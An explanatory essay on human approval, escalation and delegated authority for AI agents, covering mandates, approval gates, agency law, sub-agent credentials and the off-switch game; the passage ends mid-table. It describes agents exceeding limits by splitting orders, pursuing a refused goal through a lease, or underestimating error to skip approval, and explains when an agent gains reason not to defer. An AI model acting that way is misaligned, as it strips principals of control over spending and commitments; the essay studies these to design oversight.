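# Human approval and escalation for AI agents acting under delegated authority

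## What acting under delegated authority means for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, spending money or changing records. It usually acts on behalf of a person or an organisation, and has only the authority it was given. Employees have the same kind of limits; a purchasing buyer may sign for small orders but must take large ones to a manager. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of approving every action. Human approval and escalation are for the remaining cases, in which an agent has reached the limit of what it may do alone and someone with more authority has to decide.

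Suppose a company of forty people has an agent keep its office supplied and lets it buy supplies and equipment without asking, up to $500 an order. The company is the *principal*, the party that grants the authority, and the agent is the *delegate*, the party that uses it on the principal's behalf. The agent's *mandate* is the stated scope of what it may do without asking. A fuller mandate would also cover such things as data and counterparties, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) includes among an agent's "authorisation boundaries". Now the office printer breaks, and the best replacement the agent finds costs $740, which is over its limit. The office manager has authority over equipment purchases of up to $5,000 and is therefore the *approver*, the person entitled to decide on the agent's request.

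Someone other than the principal can approve an agent's actions. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the principal, who grants the objective and the authority, from a human operator who may approve, monitor or take over on the principal's behalf. A third group is affected by the agent's actions but has delegated nothing. The staff who will use the new printer belong to this group because they have an interest in the choice but no power to authorise it.

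### The stages of a request

When the agent reaches its limit, it pauses, sends the office manager a request listing the options, waits for an answer, and then either places the order or drops the matter. Each of these steps can fail in a different way.

Either the AI model or its *harness*, the software that manages the model's tools, memory and permissions, has to compare the order with the mandate to detect that it has reached the limit. Either can miss this. The listed price may be $490, but delivery and tax could take the total over $500. Or the agent may buy a printer for $460 and its second paper tray and toner for $280, in two orders that each fall under $500. Zhu and Cai describe this problem more generally, noting that a sequence of calls can add up to a result outside the rules even though each call was within them.

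*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) specifies how to pause an agent while it waits for a decision. Its "Escalate" operation takes the agent's current state, the context of the decision and the authority that should decide, which may be a person, an agent with wider authority or an external workflow. It registers the request as pending, suspends the agent, and resumes it only when a response arrives. This requires software that can save a half-finished task, notify the right party and return the reply to the agent. Without such software, the agent may lose its place in the task. The pause may also cover too little, so that the purchase waits but the agent still cancels the service contract on the old printer.

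The agent then has to put the decision to the office manager: buy the $740 printer, buy a slower one for $480 (which the agent could have done without asking), repair the old one for $150, or wait. According to Zhu and Cai, approval prompts can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that matters has been made, and a confident recommendation encourages people to approve it without scrutiny. Omitting an option does as much damage. If the agent leaves out the repair, the office manager can still choose freely between printers but may not know that the old one can be fixed.

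The approver may never answer. In *Faramesh* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions before they run, a waiting action can leave the queue when a person approves or rejects it, when it times out, or when new information arrives about policy or circumstances. Somebody has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers by the deadline, a rule known as the *default on silence*. If the agent has asked to buy a printer, the sensible default is not to buy it. Answers can also fail. "Fine, go ahead" doesn't choose between four options, a colleague without spending authority may reply first, and the approver may barely look at the request. In a test described in Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, people caught only 143 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands.

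By the time the agent acts, the $740 printer may cost $910. The office manager's yes is then a *stale approval*, because the circumstances changed before the action ran. *Faramesh* handles this by adding the approval to the system's record of the situation and testing the action again under the same rules, so an approval never releases an action directly. The second test catches only changes that reach the record, so it would miss a new price that no one has looked up. Refusals also need care, because an agent that still has the goal of getting the office printing may repeat the request an hour later, or find a lease at $60 a month, which is below the limit.

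### Four things people call "human in the loop"

Two systems can both have a "human in the loop" and give people quite different control, because the phrase covers at least four arrangements.

An *approval gate* is a point, set in advance, at which an action cannot run until someone approves it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), which discusses agents in regulated settings such as public administration, calls the gate a checkpoint and defines it as a pause at a predetermined step, regardless of the quality of the agent's output or how confident the agent is. Auditors therefore know where to look for the review. The $500 limit is slightly looser because it depends on the size of the order, but the agent's opinion still plays no part in the test.

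*Escalation* means passing a decision from the agent to someone with more authority. When the agent starts the escalation itself, the process depends on the agent's judgement, which a gate does not require. Suppose the agent is ordering a $300 printer, which is well within its mandate, but the terms of sale tie the company to one brand of cartridge for three years. No gate stops the order, and the office manager hears of it only if the agent recognises that the terms go beyond what the company had in mind. Safin and Balta recommend escalation where an agent's reliability is uneven and nobody can specify in advance when it will need help. However, an agent that is wrong but confident will go ahead without escalating.

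In one worked example, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents, summarise them and email each one to the responsible unit. An expert originally confirmed each dispatch, but the designers removed this checkpoint as the classifier grew more accurate. The system now refers a document to an expert only when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. This lets experts focus on doubtful cases, but a document misrouted with high confidence is sent without review, and the first person likely to notice the error is the recipient.

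A *clarification question* asks for missing information, such as "Does the printer have to take A3 paper?" Answering "yes" to that question does not raise the limit to $740. Clarification questions and permission requests are easy to confuse, partly because both can use the same mechanism. According to Zhu and Cai, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools, has one mechanism for obtaining either input or confirmation partway through a task. The Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents exchange work, has an "input-required" state for tasks that need something more before they continue. If a log records only that the user replied, nobody can tell later whether the reply was consent.

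*Review after the act* lets the agent go ahead and then shows a person the result. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the software around language-model agents, places the inspection before the agent commits or continues. What the review can change therefore depends on what counts as committing. If the agent has filled a basket but not checked out, the office manager can still decide whether the purchase happens, so the review is really an approval gate. If the order has gone to the seller, the office manager can only decide whether to ask for a refund.

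### Consenting, watching and undoing

Safin and Balta use a five-level scale of autonomy, adapted from Feng and colleagues, on which the human's role runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The last two roles differ in what happens when the human does nothing. An office manager who spends the day in meetings holds up a printer purchase as an approver, but as an observer lets it go through. To stop the purchase, an observer has to notice the order, understand what is wrong with it, and intervene before it takes effect.

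Better displays seem to help people notice when an agent needs attention more than they help people intervene. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers did matched coding tasks with and without a tool for planning the work of several agents and seeing which ones needed attention. The tool raised the rate at which they completed tickets by 63%, but it did not significantly improve their sense of control or how well they thought they had redirected the agents. The tasks were short and the group was small, but the result fits Zhu and Cai's warning that it is a mistake to treat the existence of a takeover button as proof of control.

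According to Safin and Balta, the system's design determines whether a human must approve an action, while how the tool works and how practical a reversal would be determine whether anyone can undo it. The office manager can return a boxed printer within the seller's return period, but a machine made to order may be impossible to return, even if someone approved the purchase beforehand. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by having the agent write a draft or pending record, which takes effect only when someone commits it.

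Deciding which actions are reversible takes judgement, and published sources differ even on email. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sending emails among irreversible actions, alongside deleting files and making purchases. Safin and Balta class the emails sent by their document-sorting agent as reversible, and note that recipients can help correct errors. That seems right for a letter sent to the wrong department, but it would be wrong for one that disclosed someone's medical record, because the disclosure cannot be undone.

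### What asking costs

Requiring consent before every action would prevent many of these failures but would also remove most of the reason for having an agent. Each request takes some of the approver's time and attention, and the work stops until they answer. Acting without asking risks both harm and unauthorised commitments, which are separate problems. Even if the $740 printer is a bargain, the company would have bought it without approval from anyone authorised to buy it.

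According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), people click "approve" by reflex when an agent prompts them too often, but the agent can do irreversible damage if it prompts them too rarely. Each extra request therefore takes time and can also make people review the other requests less carefully. The paper proposes sorting actions before a person sees any of them. One set of rules blocks dangerous actions, a second allows low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the actions that neither set covers.

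Sorting rules are harder to write than they look. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives one as a formula, in which an agent escalates if any of three conditions holds:

*p* < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > *B*

Here *p* is the agent's probability of success, τ is a confidence threshold and *B* is the amount the agent may spend alone. The printer meets the third condition because 740 is more than 500. But the same guide counts purchases as irreversible, so on a literal reading the second condition sends every purchase to the office manager, even a box of pens, and the spending limit has no effect. The formula also has no term for the approver's time.

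That time is under more pressure when one person runs several agents, as many people now do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, in the week before June 11, 2026. About a third of users outside the company had at least two agents running at once at some point that week, and most of those never went beyond two. Among OpenAI's own staff, who face no usage limits and know the tools well, 28.6% ran five or more. Long and colleagues also interviewed 14 developers recruited for their experience of running several agents at once, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at a time. The developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed input, so even a properly sent request can sit unseen.

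*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) observes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. This is a fair objection, since an agent waiting for approval may cost the company very little. The interruptions are harder to dismiss, because someone with five agents that each ask a question every ten minutes gets a request every two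 minutes on average, and in that time has to recall which task it belongs to, judge it, and get back to their own work.

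## How authority is granted, limited and passed on

Some of these interruptions come from questions that the company could have settled before the agent started. For example, the instruction "Keep the office supplied, up to $500 an order" leaves unclear whether delivery counts towards the limit, whether the agent may sign a lease, and which sellers it may use, so the agent has to guess or ask.

### What a mandate should state

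Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes that organisations write a "delegation contract" for each workflow in which an agent acts. The contract is an internal record, not a legal agreement. It covers what the agent may do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop, and who can withdraw its authority. In the main example, an agent that handles billing enquiries may send a standard reply about the status of an invoice, but it may not waive a fee, change payment terms or close a complaint from a customer in hardship.

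These actions can all happen on one screen and concern one customer, but Holmström treats each as a separate grant of authority, because an agent that drafts good replies may still be bad at judging who deserves a refund. Authority can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. If an agent drafts messages in the same window staff use to send them, a small software change can let the agent send them itself.

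A mandate along these lines for the office-supply agent might read as follows.

| Part of the mandate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the office stocked and its equipment working |
| Permitted actions | Compare prices, order from approved sellers, arrange returns |
| Reserved actions | Leases, service contracts, and any terms that outlast the purchase |
| Spending | $500 an order with tax and delivery, and $2,000 a month; related orders count as one |
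| Data | May read stock records and old invoices; may give sellers the office address but no staff details |
| Evidence needed | A price checked the same day and a record that the office needs the item |
| Conditions for asking | Anything over a limit, a new seller, unusual terms, or conflicting instructions |
| Duration | Until 30 June, or until the model, its tools or the purchasing policy changes |
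| Revocation | The office manager or finance director may suspend the agent at any time; it then places no new orders and lists the open ones |

The spending entry stops the agent from splitting a $740 purchase into two orders, and the reserved actions cover the $60-a-month lease and the printer that ties the company to one brand of cartridge. Holmström wants the manager who runs the workflow to own this record, and a more senior manager to approve the agent's level of autonomy before the agent can change records or write to outsiders. The proposal is sensible, but Holmström reports no trial of it, so nobody knows how far such records reduce unauthorised actions.

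### Fixing instructions before the agent acts

An agent that takes only permitted actions can still cause harm that builds up over many of them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. The agent declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal breaks a rule, but together they keep the leader from meeting a commitment to supervise students.

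Under "anticipatory oversight", the leader writes down the conditions for the agent's work before the work starts, then inspects what the agent did and revises the conditions. This "normative agenda" contains purposes, boundaries, triggers for escalation, and considerations for the agent to weigh when the rules don't settle a case. One consideration might be that students need timely access to their supervisor. The considerations are defaults with exceptions. For instance, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but perhaps not when the journalist is a long-standing collaborator.

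Nobody can list every such exception beforehand. The leader may not realise that she holds a commitment until she sees a week of refusals that conflict with it, which is why the paper emphasises inspection so heavily. An escalation trigger can also be based on a pattern, so that the agent has to stop after turning away, say, three students in a week.

The approach reduces the number of separate approvals, but the leader has to spend time on reviews instead. If she skips them, the document alone gives her no real oversight. The paper argues that she is answerable for harm within her role even if she prepared carefully and could not have foreseen it. Answerable here means that she owes the people affected an explanation, not that she is to blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid. The paper replies that she had that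 opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. This seems a fair basis for demanding an explanation, though it doesn't settle who should pay for the damage.

### The delegation envelope

*Toward a Science of Intent* puts the limits of a mandate in a form that software could check. Its "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that an agent may take alone:

*D* = { *a* in *A* : σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*) }

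*A* contains every action open to the agent, and an action *a* belongs to the envelope *D* only if it meets four conditions:

- σ, the semantic condition: the action does what the person asked for.
- ε, the evidentiary condition: it rests on information that is current and allowed.
- π, the procedural condition: the agent follows a permitted method.
- ι, the institutional condition: the agent has the necessary role and permission.

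The paper's example is a request to rebook a business trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must also use airline data less than 15 minutes old. Suppose the original ticket cost $310. A domestic flight in the same cabin at $450 adds $140, so it falls inside the envelope if the agent has just checked the price. It falls outside if the price comes from an hour-old search. A flight at $540 also falls outside because it adds $230.

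The paper says the agent should ask when it is at the boundary, for example when a fare increase comes close to the cap. But the definition sorts every action into "inside" or "outside" and doesn't specify how close to the boundary counts as being at it. A company that wants the agent to ask about increases close to the cap has to set its own margin, such as any increase between $180 and $200.

Software can compare a fare with a cap exactly. It can't be so sure that it has picked the right meeting from a crowded calendar. The second version of the envelope therefore uses probabilities:

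*D*<sub>α</sub> = { *a* in *A* : Pr[σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*)) }

Here *R*(*a*) is a score for how severe the action's consequences could be, and α turns that score into a required probability, which never falls as severity rises. Suppose the agent puts the chance that it has the right meeting at 0.99, that its information is sound at 0.98, that its method is permitted at 0.99, and that it has authority at 0.97. If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is

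0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.93

If the company requires 0.90 for a free hold on a seat and 0.98 for a non-refundable ticket, the agent may hold the seat but must ask before buying. Errors may occur together, since an agent that has the wrong meeting probably has the wrong arrival time too. In that case the combined figure could be as high as 0.97, which is still too low for the purchase.

The numbers are hard to obtain. To show with 95% confidence that such purchases are right at least 98% of the time, the company would need about 150 in a row without an error, and someone would have to judge every one. The severity score depends on policy as much as measurement, because the company has to decide how bad a missed meeting is compared with a wasted $450. A probability is also an odd way to describe permission. If the agent is only 97% sure that it may buy the ticket, it should look up the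 rule or ask, however confident it is about the flight. The paper allows for this elsewhere by recommending that the agent seek approval whenever authority is the main thing missing. It presents the framework as a research agenda and reports no experiments.

### The law of agency

Courts have long had to decide what a person acting for someone else was entitled to do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises the American rules. An agent has *actual authority* to do something if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it to act that way. It also has a duty to stay within that authority.

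Because the test applies at the time of the action, authority can lapse before anyone withdraws it. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the company announces that it will close the office next month, a human buyer should realise that the standing permission to replace broken printers no longer applies. An AI agent that checks only the $500 limit would miss this.

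An agent may also take steps that its instructions don't mention if they are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, according to the Restatement's section on the scope of authority, reproduced in Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks. In the casebook's example, an instruction to fix the brakes on a car seems to cover ordering parts but not opening a laboratory to develop new brakes. An agent that knows what the principal meant must interpret the instruction that way. A buyer told to "get us a printer, whatever it costs" by a manager known to exaggerate can't rely on the literal words.

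An agent's incidental acts can have large consequences. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over whether terms printed on packages of roof shingles applied to homeowners whose roofers had ordered the shingles and opened the packages. An AI agent that accepts a seller's terms while ordering a printer raises a similar question about whether those terms apply to the person it acts for.

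A private limit may not protect the principal from outsiders. Under the rule of *apparent authority*, an agent can bind the principal if a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. If the company introduces an employee to the seller as its purchasing manager and never mentions the $500 limit, the seller may be able to hold the company to a $740 order.

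### Why an AI system is not a legal agent

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. Kleinberger's textbook (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even if it acts as an intermediary. Companies can be agents because the law treats them as persons. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that a company still has directors and officers whom courts can hold responsible, and that no AI system has legal personhood.

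This leaves the principal more exposed, because it can't shift responsibility to the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about automated trading, as an example of an algorithm's conduct binding the business that deployed it, whether or not anyone had foreseen the particular trades.

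The seller also loses a possible remedy when the agent is an AI. According to Singapore Law Watch, a human agent who exceeds their authority is liable to the third party for wrongly implying that they had it. An AI agent has no money to pay such a claim, so any loss must fall on the seller, the company or perhaps the developer. An AI agent also does not owe the company the legal duties of loyalty and obedience that a human agent would owe, so the company has to get the same protection from the mandate, technical controls and its contracts with suppliers.

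It is still unclear when an AI agent's actions create a contract. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning to investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that the law is unsettled on whether such actions can bind the user or the company that deploys the agent. A court might therefore enforce an order that a company never approved, or decline to enforce one that the company wanted. Blycha and colleagues also report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts.

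### Passing authority down a chain

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents, a practice called *sub-delegation*. For example, an office manager might authorise a lead agent to handle purchasing, and the lead agent might create a sub-agent to order up to $120 of toner from one seller by the end of the day.

A human agent generally can't appoint a substitute without the principal's express or implied consent, except for purely mechanical tasks. The principal chose that agent for their judgement and may not trust someone else's. Under the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent with consent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Blycha and colleagues note that the rule on consent doesn't strictly apply when one AI agent creates another, because neither is an agent in law. They argue that the reason behind it may apply more strongly, since software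 can create sub-agents faster than a principal can review them. A mandate should therefore state whether the agent may create sub-agents, how many, and whether those may create others.

Nobody can pass on authority they don't have, so each delegation may keep or tighten the limits but never loosen them. *Toward a Science of Intent* shows that if every condition on the sub-agent is at least as strict as the matching condition on the lead agent, the sub-agent's envelope fits inside the lead agent's. This guarantee fails if the sub-agent gains a new tool or a new kind of action. Even with a $120 limit, a toner-buying agent with access to the company's email could do things that the office manager never delegated.

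Narrowing the authority at each link doesn't limit the total either. Ten sub-agents could each place a $480 order, within the $500 limit, and together spend $4,800 against a monthly budget of $2,000. To prevent this, the paper adds a condition on the whole sequence of actions, which can cover cumulative risk and the order of steps. The condition can also separate duties, so that whoever drafts a payment may not approve it. In practice, the sub-agents need a shared record of spending that each one checks and updates before it buys.

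Credentials can enforce these limits outside the company's own systems. A credential is a digitally signed statement that a seller or another company's software can check. Blycha and colleagues build on credentials in their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Organisations register their agents and attach machine-readable legal instruments to them, and software tests each governed action against those instruments before the action runs. When an agent creates a sub-agent, the sub-agent's credential derives from the agent's own and cannot grant more authority.

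When the sub-agent orders toner, the seller's software would check that the company's agent is on the register, that the signatures are valid, and that no credential in the chain has expired or been revoked. It would also check that the sub-agent's $120 limit is no higher than the lead agent's $500 limit. An $800 credential would fail this check because the lead agent can't grant more than its own limit.

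Ordinary access controls do less than this. They might let the agent use the seller's website without checking how much it spends there, so an agent can exceed its mandate without breaking into anything. But credentials can't show whether the office needs the toner, and they protect the company only if sellers check them, because an agent with a saved card number could buy from a seller that doesn't.

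### Withdrawing authority

A company that revokes authority has to revoke it from every agent that received some of it. If the office manager suspends the lead agent but the toner agent still has a working password, purchases continue. AULA invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, so the company doesn't have to track down each sub-agent. An unregistered copy of the agent would have no derived credential to revoke, but participating sellers would refuse to deal with it.

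A seller may continue to accept a revoked credential until it learns of the revocation or the credential expires. If the company revokes a credential at 9 a.m. and it expires at 6 p.m., a seller that misses the notice could accept orders for another nine hours. A credential that lasts 15 minutes limits the delay to 15 minutes, but the agent then has to renew it all day and stops working if the renewal service fails.

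The law has a similar gap. Under the Restatement, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, but apparent authority lasts as long as a third party can reasonably believe the agent is still authorized. The company should therefore tell its regular sellers about a revocation, as well as its agents. Blycha and colleagues suggest that companies could agree by contract to treat an electronic revocation as notice, though whether it would also count as notice to everyone else depends on legislation.

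Revoking an agent's authority stops new actions but doesn't undo or finish earlier ones. The agent may have a seat on hold, a half-finished return or an order that the seller has already accepted. If a sudden stop would cause heavy losses, AULA lets the company narrow the agent's authority instead, for example to cancellations and returns. The design still needs testing, and simulations are under way. AULA does not yet have a detailed specification of how an agent would present its credentials to another organisation.

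### When principals disagree

Suppose a company's office manager tells its agent to replace the printer by Friday, and the finance director tells it to buy no equipment until July. The Restatement requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal designates, but it doesn't rank those people. The mandate has to rank them, perhaps by giving the finance director the final decision on spending freezes. Without a ranking, the safest course is usually to do only what both allow and tell both about the conflict. Waiting can still favour one side. Here it gives the finance director what she wants, but if the dispute were about cancelling a contract before it renewed, it would favour whoever wanted to keep the contract.

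Many assistants are poorly designed for such conflicts. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that serve one user but come to involve other people. It notes that standard chat formats usually put all human input under a single "user" role, and that training often combines people's preferences into one objective. Such a system could treat the two instructions as one person changing their mind. It may also mistake a bystander's words for its user's. The software around the model therefore needs to record who sent each message and what that person may decide.

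The problem is harder if the principals are separate organisations. Suppose one agent acts for both the company, which is selling its old printer, and the firm next door, which wants to buy it. The company would accept as little as $150 and the neighbour would pay up to $300. A human agent must deal fairly with both sides, tell them that they share an agent, and disclose facts that would reasonably affect their judgement. Their price limits are such facts, but each side has good reason to keep its own secret. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal can say that it doesn't wish to know something, so both sides could agree at the start that the agent will keep their limits private. These duties don't bind an AI agent by law, so the two firms would have to write them into its instructions.

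As another safeguard, AULA lets certain actions go ahead only if systems run separately by each party approve them. This prevents the agent from committing one firm on the other's word alone. It also lets either firm block the sale, so the firms need to agree beforehand what happens if they can't settle on a price.

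## When an agent should stop and ask, and whether agents do

The office-supply agent must ask, under its mandate, when a purchase is over a limit, the seller is new, the terms are unusual or its instructions conflict. Software can check the first two conditions, but the company depends on the agent to notice the others. How often the agent asks at the right moment depends on the triggers the company chooses and on the agent's judgement in cases that no rule covers.

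### Fixed rules, doubt and the risk grid

A fixed rule stops the agent whenever an action has a feature that the company named in advance, usually that it can't be undone, reaches someone outside the organisation, or costs more than a set amount. Such a rule applies however sure the agent is, but it doesn't separate trivial actions from important ones. If every outside message needs approval, the office manager has to approve "Thanks, the toner arrived" as well as a promise to buy 40 boxes. A spending limit misses commitments that have no price, such as telling a supplier that it will get first refusal on next year's contract. All three rules miss small internal errors that build up, like a wrong stock count that the agent copies forward each week. They also miss failures to act, such as letting a warranty claim lapse, because there is no action to stop.

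Letting the agent ask whenever it is unsure covers situations nobody foresaw, but it works only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the office manager asks for "the usual toner" and the agent finds a matching invoice from last month. The invoice was for a printer the company has since scrapped, but the agent has no reason to doubt it, so it orders the wrong toner without asking.

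Companies can instead sort decisions by type before the agent faces them. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, sorts them on a grid by risk and ambiguity. Risk is how much harm a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to reverse. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open. The briefing illustrates the grid with One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that had more than fifty agents running in early 2026.

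| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: an agent sorts customers into groups for marketing | Consequential: an agent upgrades a customer's plan within set limits |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: an agent drafts campaign ideas and staff choose among them | Strategic: agents recommend how to manage power use in the network and people decide |

The grid separates high risk from the need for a person's approval. One NZ decided that it must never give a customer a wrong price, but each price has a correct answer, so limits and testing can do much to prevent errors. The company judged that having a person answer every customer question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. A person's decision matters more in the network case, because data cannot settle the trade-off between reliability, cost and customer experience.

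However, the grid sorts types of decision, so individual cases can end up in the wrong box. Buying a $300 printer looks routine, but it ties the company to one brand of cartridge. Decisions also move between boxes, and somebody has to notice and change the rules. One NZ's marketing teams began with agents that drafted content and are now developing agents that run whole campaigns, which MIT CISR describes as a shift from exploratory to strategic. The briefing is based on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, and it doesn't measure whether firms that use the grid make fewer mistakes.

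### What a question is worth

A company can also work out whether a particular question is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *h* the share of wrong actions that the approver catches, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the approver stops some of the errors and the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *h*)*L*, but the company also pays *c*. Asking is cheaper when

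*p*(1 − *h*)*L* + *c* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to pay a $10,000 invoice, the chance of an error is 2%, and asking costs $25 in the approver's time and delay. If the approver catches 90% of errors, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $180. In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. At that rate, asking would prevent an expected loss of $27.20, only $2.20 more than it costs.

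The same formula gives the chance of error above which a question is worth asking. For this invoice, it is about 0.3% with the careful approver and 1.8% with the careless one. A company should therefore let its agents ask more often if its approvers review requests well. If they approve requests with little checking, the company would gain little from sending more and might do better to restrict what the agent can do.

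Approvers also refuse sound actions by mistake. If they wrongly refuse a share *f* of the sound actions, and each refusal loses a benefit *B*, the condition becomes

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

With *f* at 2% and *B* at $1,000, wrongful refusals add $19.60 to the cost of asking, bringing it to $44.60. That is still well below $180 but above $27.20, so the careless approver is no longer worth consulting.

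*p* is the hardest number to get. If the agent supplies it, an agent that underestimates its chance of error can skip approvals it should seek. Suppose the true chance of error is 2% but the agent puts it at 0.1%. It calculates that asking the careful approver would save $9, less than the $25 cost, and pays the invoice. The company would do better to estimate *p* from its records of similar payments. The formula also covers only mistakes, and an agent can lack authority even when *p* is zero. The formula can therefore help an agent decide when to ask within its mandate, but it can't justify exceeding that mandate.

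### Horvitz and the off-switch game

The idea of weighing a question's value against the burden it puts on the user goes back at least to Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or set up the appointment.

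Suppose that setting up an appointment saves the user one minute if they want it and wastes three if they don't, while asking first saves 0.6 of a minute if they want it and wastes 0.4 if they don't. If *q* is the chance that the user wants the appointment, acting saves an average of *q* − 3(1 − *q*) minutes and asking saves an average of 0.6*q* − 0.4(1 − *q*). The program should therefore do nothing when *q* is below 40%, ask when it is between 40% and about 87%, and act when it is higher.

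LookOut's users knew best what they wanted, so their answers were nearly always right. An approver checking a payment can be wrong about the facts, so the rule for approvals needs *h*.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, examines when a robot has reason to let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. It doesn't know *U*, and its only goal is the person's benefit. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or wait and let the person decide. The basic version assumes that the person knows whether *U* is positive, always allows the action if it is and stops it if it isn't, and can be consulted for free. Waiting is then at least as good as the robot's best choice on its own:

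E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

E means expected value. For example, a bulk order might have a 60% chance of gaining the company $300 and a 40% chance of losing it $400. Placing the order is worth 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $400 = $20 on average. Waiting for a perfect approver is worth 0.6 × $300 = $180 on average, because the approver blocks the order if it would lose money.

The paper also shows that the result weakens when the person makes mistakes. If the approver is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, waiting is still worth $146 in this example, compared with $20 for ordering at once. But if the agent is 95% sure that the order is good, ordering at once is worth $265 and waiting only $254.50, so even an agent that wants the best for the company has a reason not to wait. It would have the same reason if its 95% estimate were wrong. The off-switch game therefore supports deference by agents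 that know how uncertain they are, but a company still needs fixed gates for agents that misjudge their uncertainty.

### Missing information, unverified state and missing authority

An agent that stops also has to work out what it lacks, because a person's answer to a factual question can't give it authority. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes three things an agent may lack, each with its own response.

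A *specification gap* is missing information. A manager tells an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus, but the company has two employees named Sarah and the payment form requires a reason. The agent should ask which Sarah and what reason, and say what it will do once it has the answers.

An agent faces a *verification gap* when it can't confirm the state of the world, such as whether a server it restarted is running again. Asking for permission wouldn't help, because the manager doesn't know either. The agent should make one limited check, then continue if that answers the question and hand over to a person if it doesn't.

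An agent can have all the facts and still face an *authority gap*, where nobody with the power to approve an action has done so. For example, a user with ordinary access rights might ask for a $5,000 bonus for Sarah Smith for her fourth-quarter work. The agent should prepare the payment, state exactly what it will do, and wait for explicit approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want written policy to determine which actions need such approval, since a model may misjudge what is sensitive or be persuaded that a risky action is routine.

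They blame much of the failure to stop on how developers train and test agents. Most benchmarks score completed tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets full marks, while one that asks may run out of turns. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who found that some tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that holds back and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

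In their own test, they ran seven models, all since superseded, on 144 scenarios in personnel work and server administration. In 120 of these the agent should have stopped, and in 24 the user had already given the approval or information needed. They tried three arrangements. The first was a prompt that told the agent to work efficiently and not delay. The second was a more cautious prompt that told it not to guess and to make sure users wanted sensitive actions. The third added a software checkpoint that looked for missing fields, checked the system's state, and had a separate model judge whether the user had authorised the action. Results from four of the models show the range.

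| Model | "Do not delay" | Cautious prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
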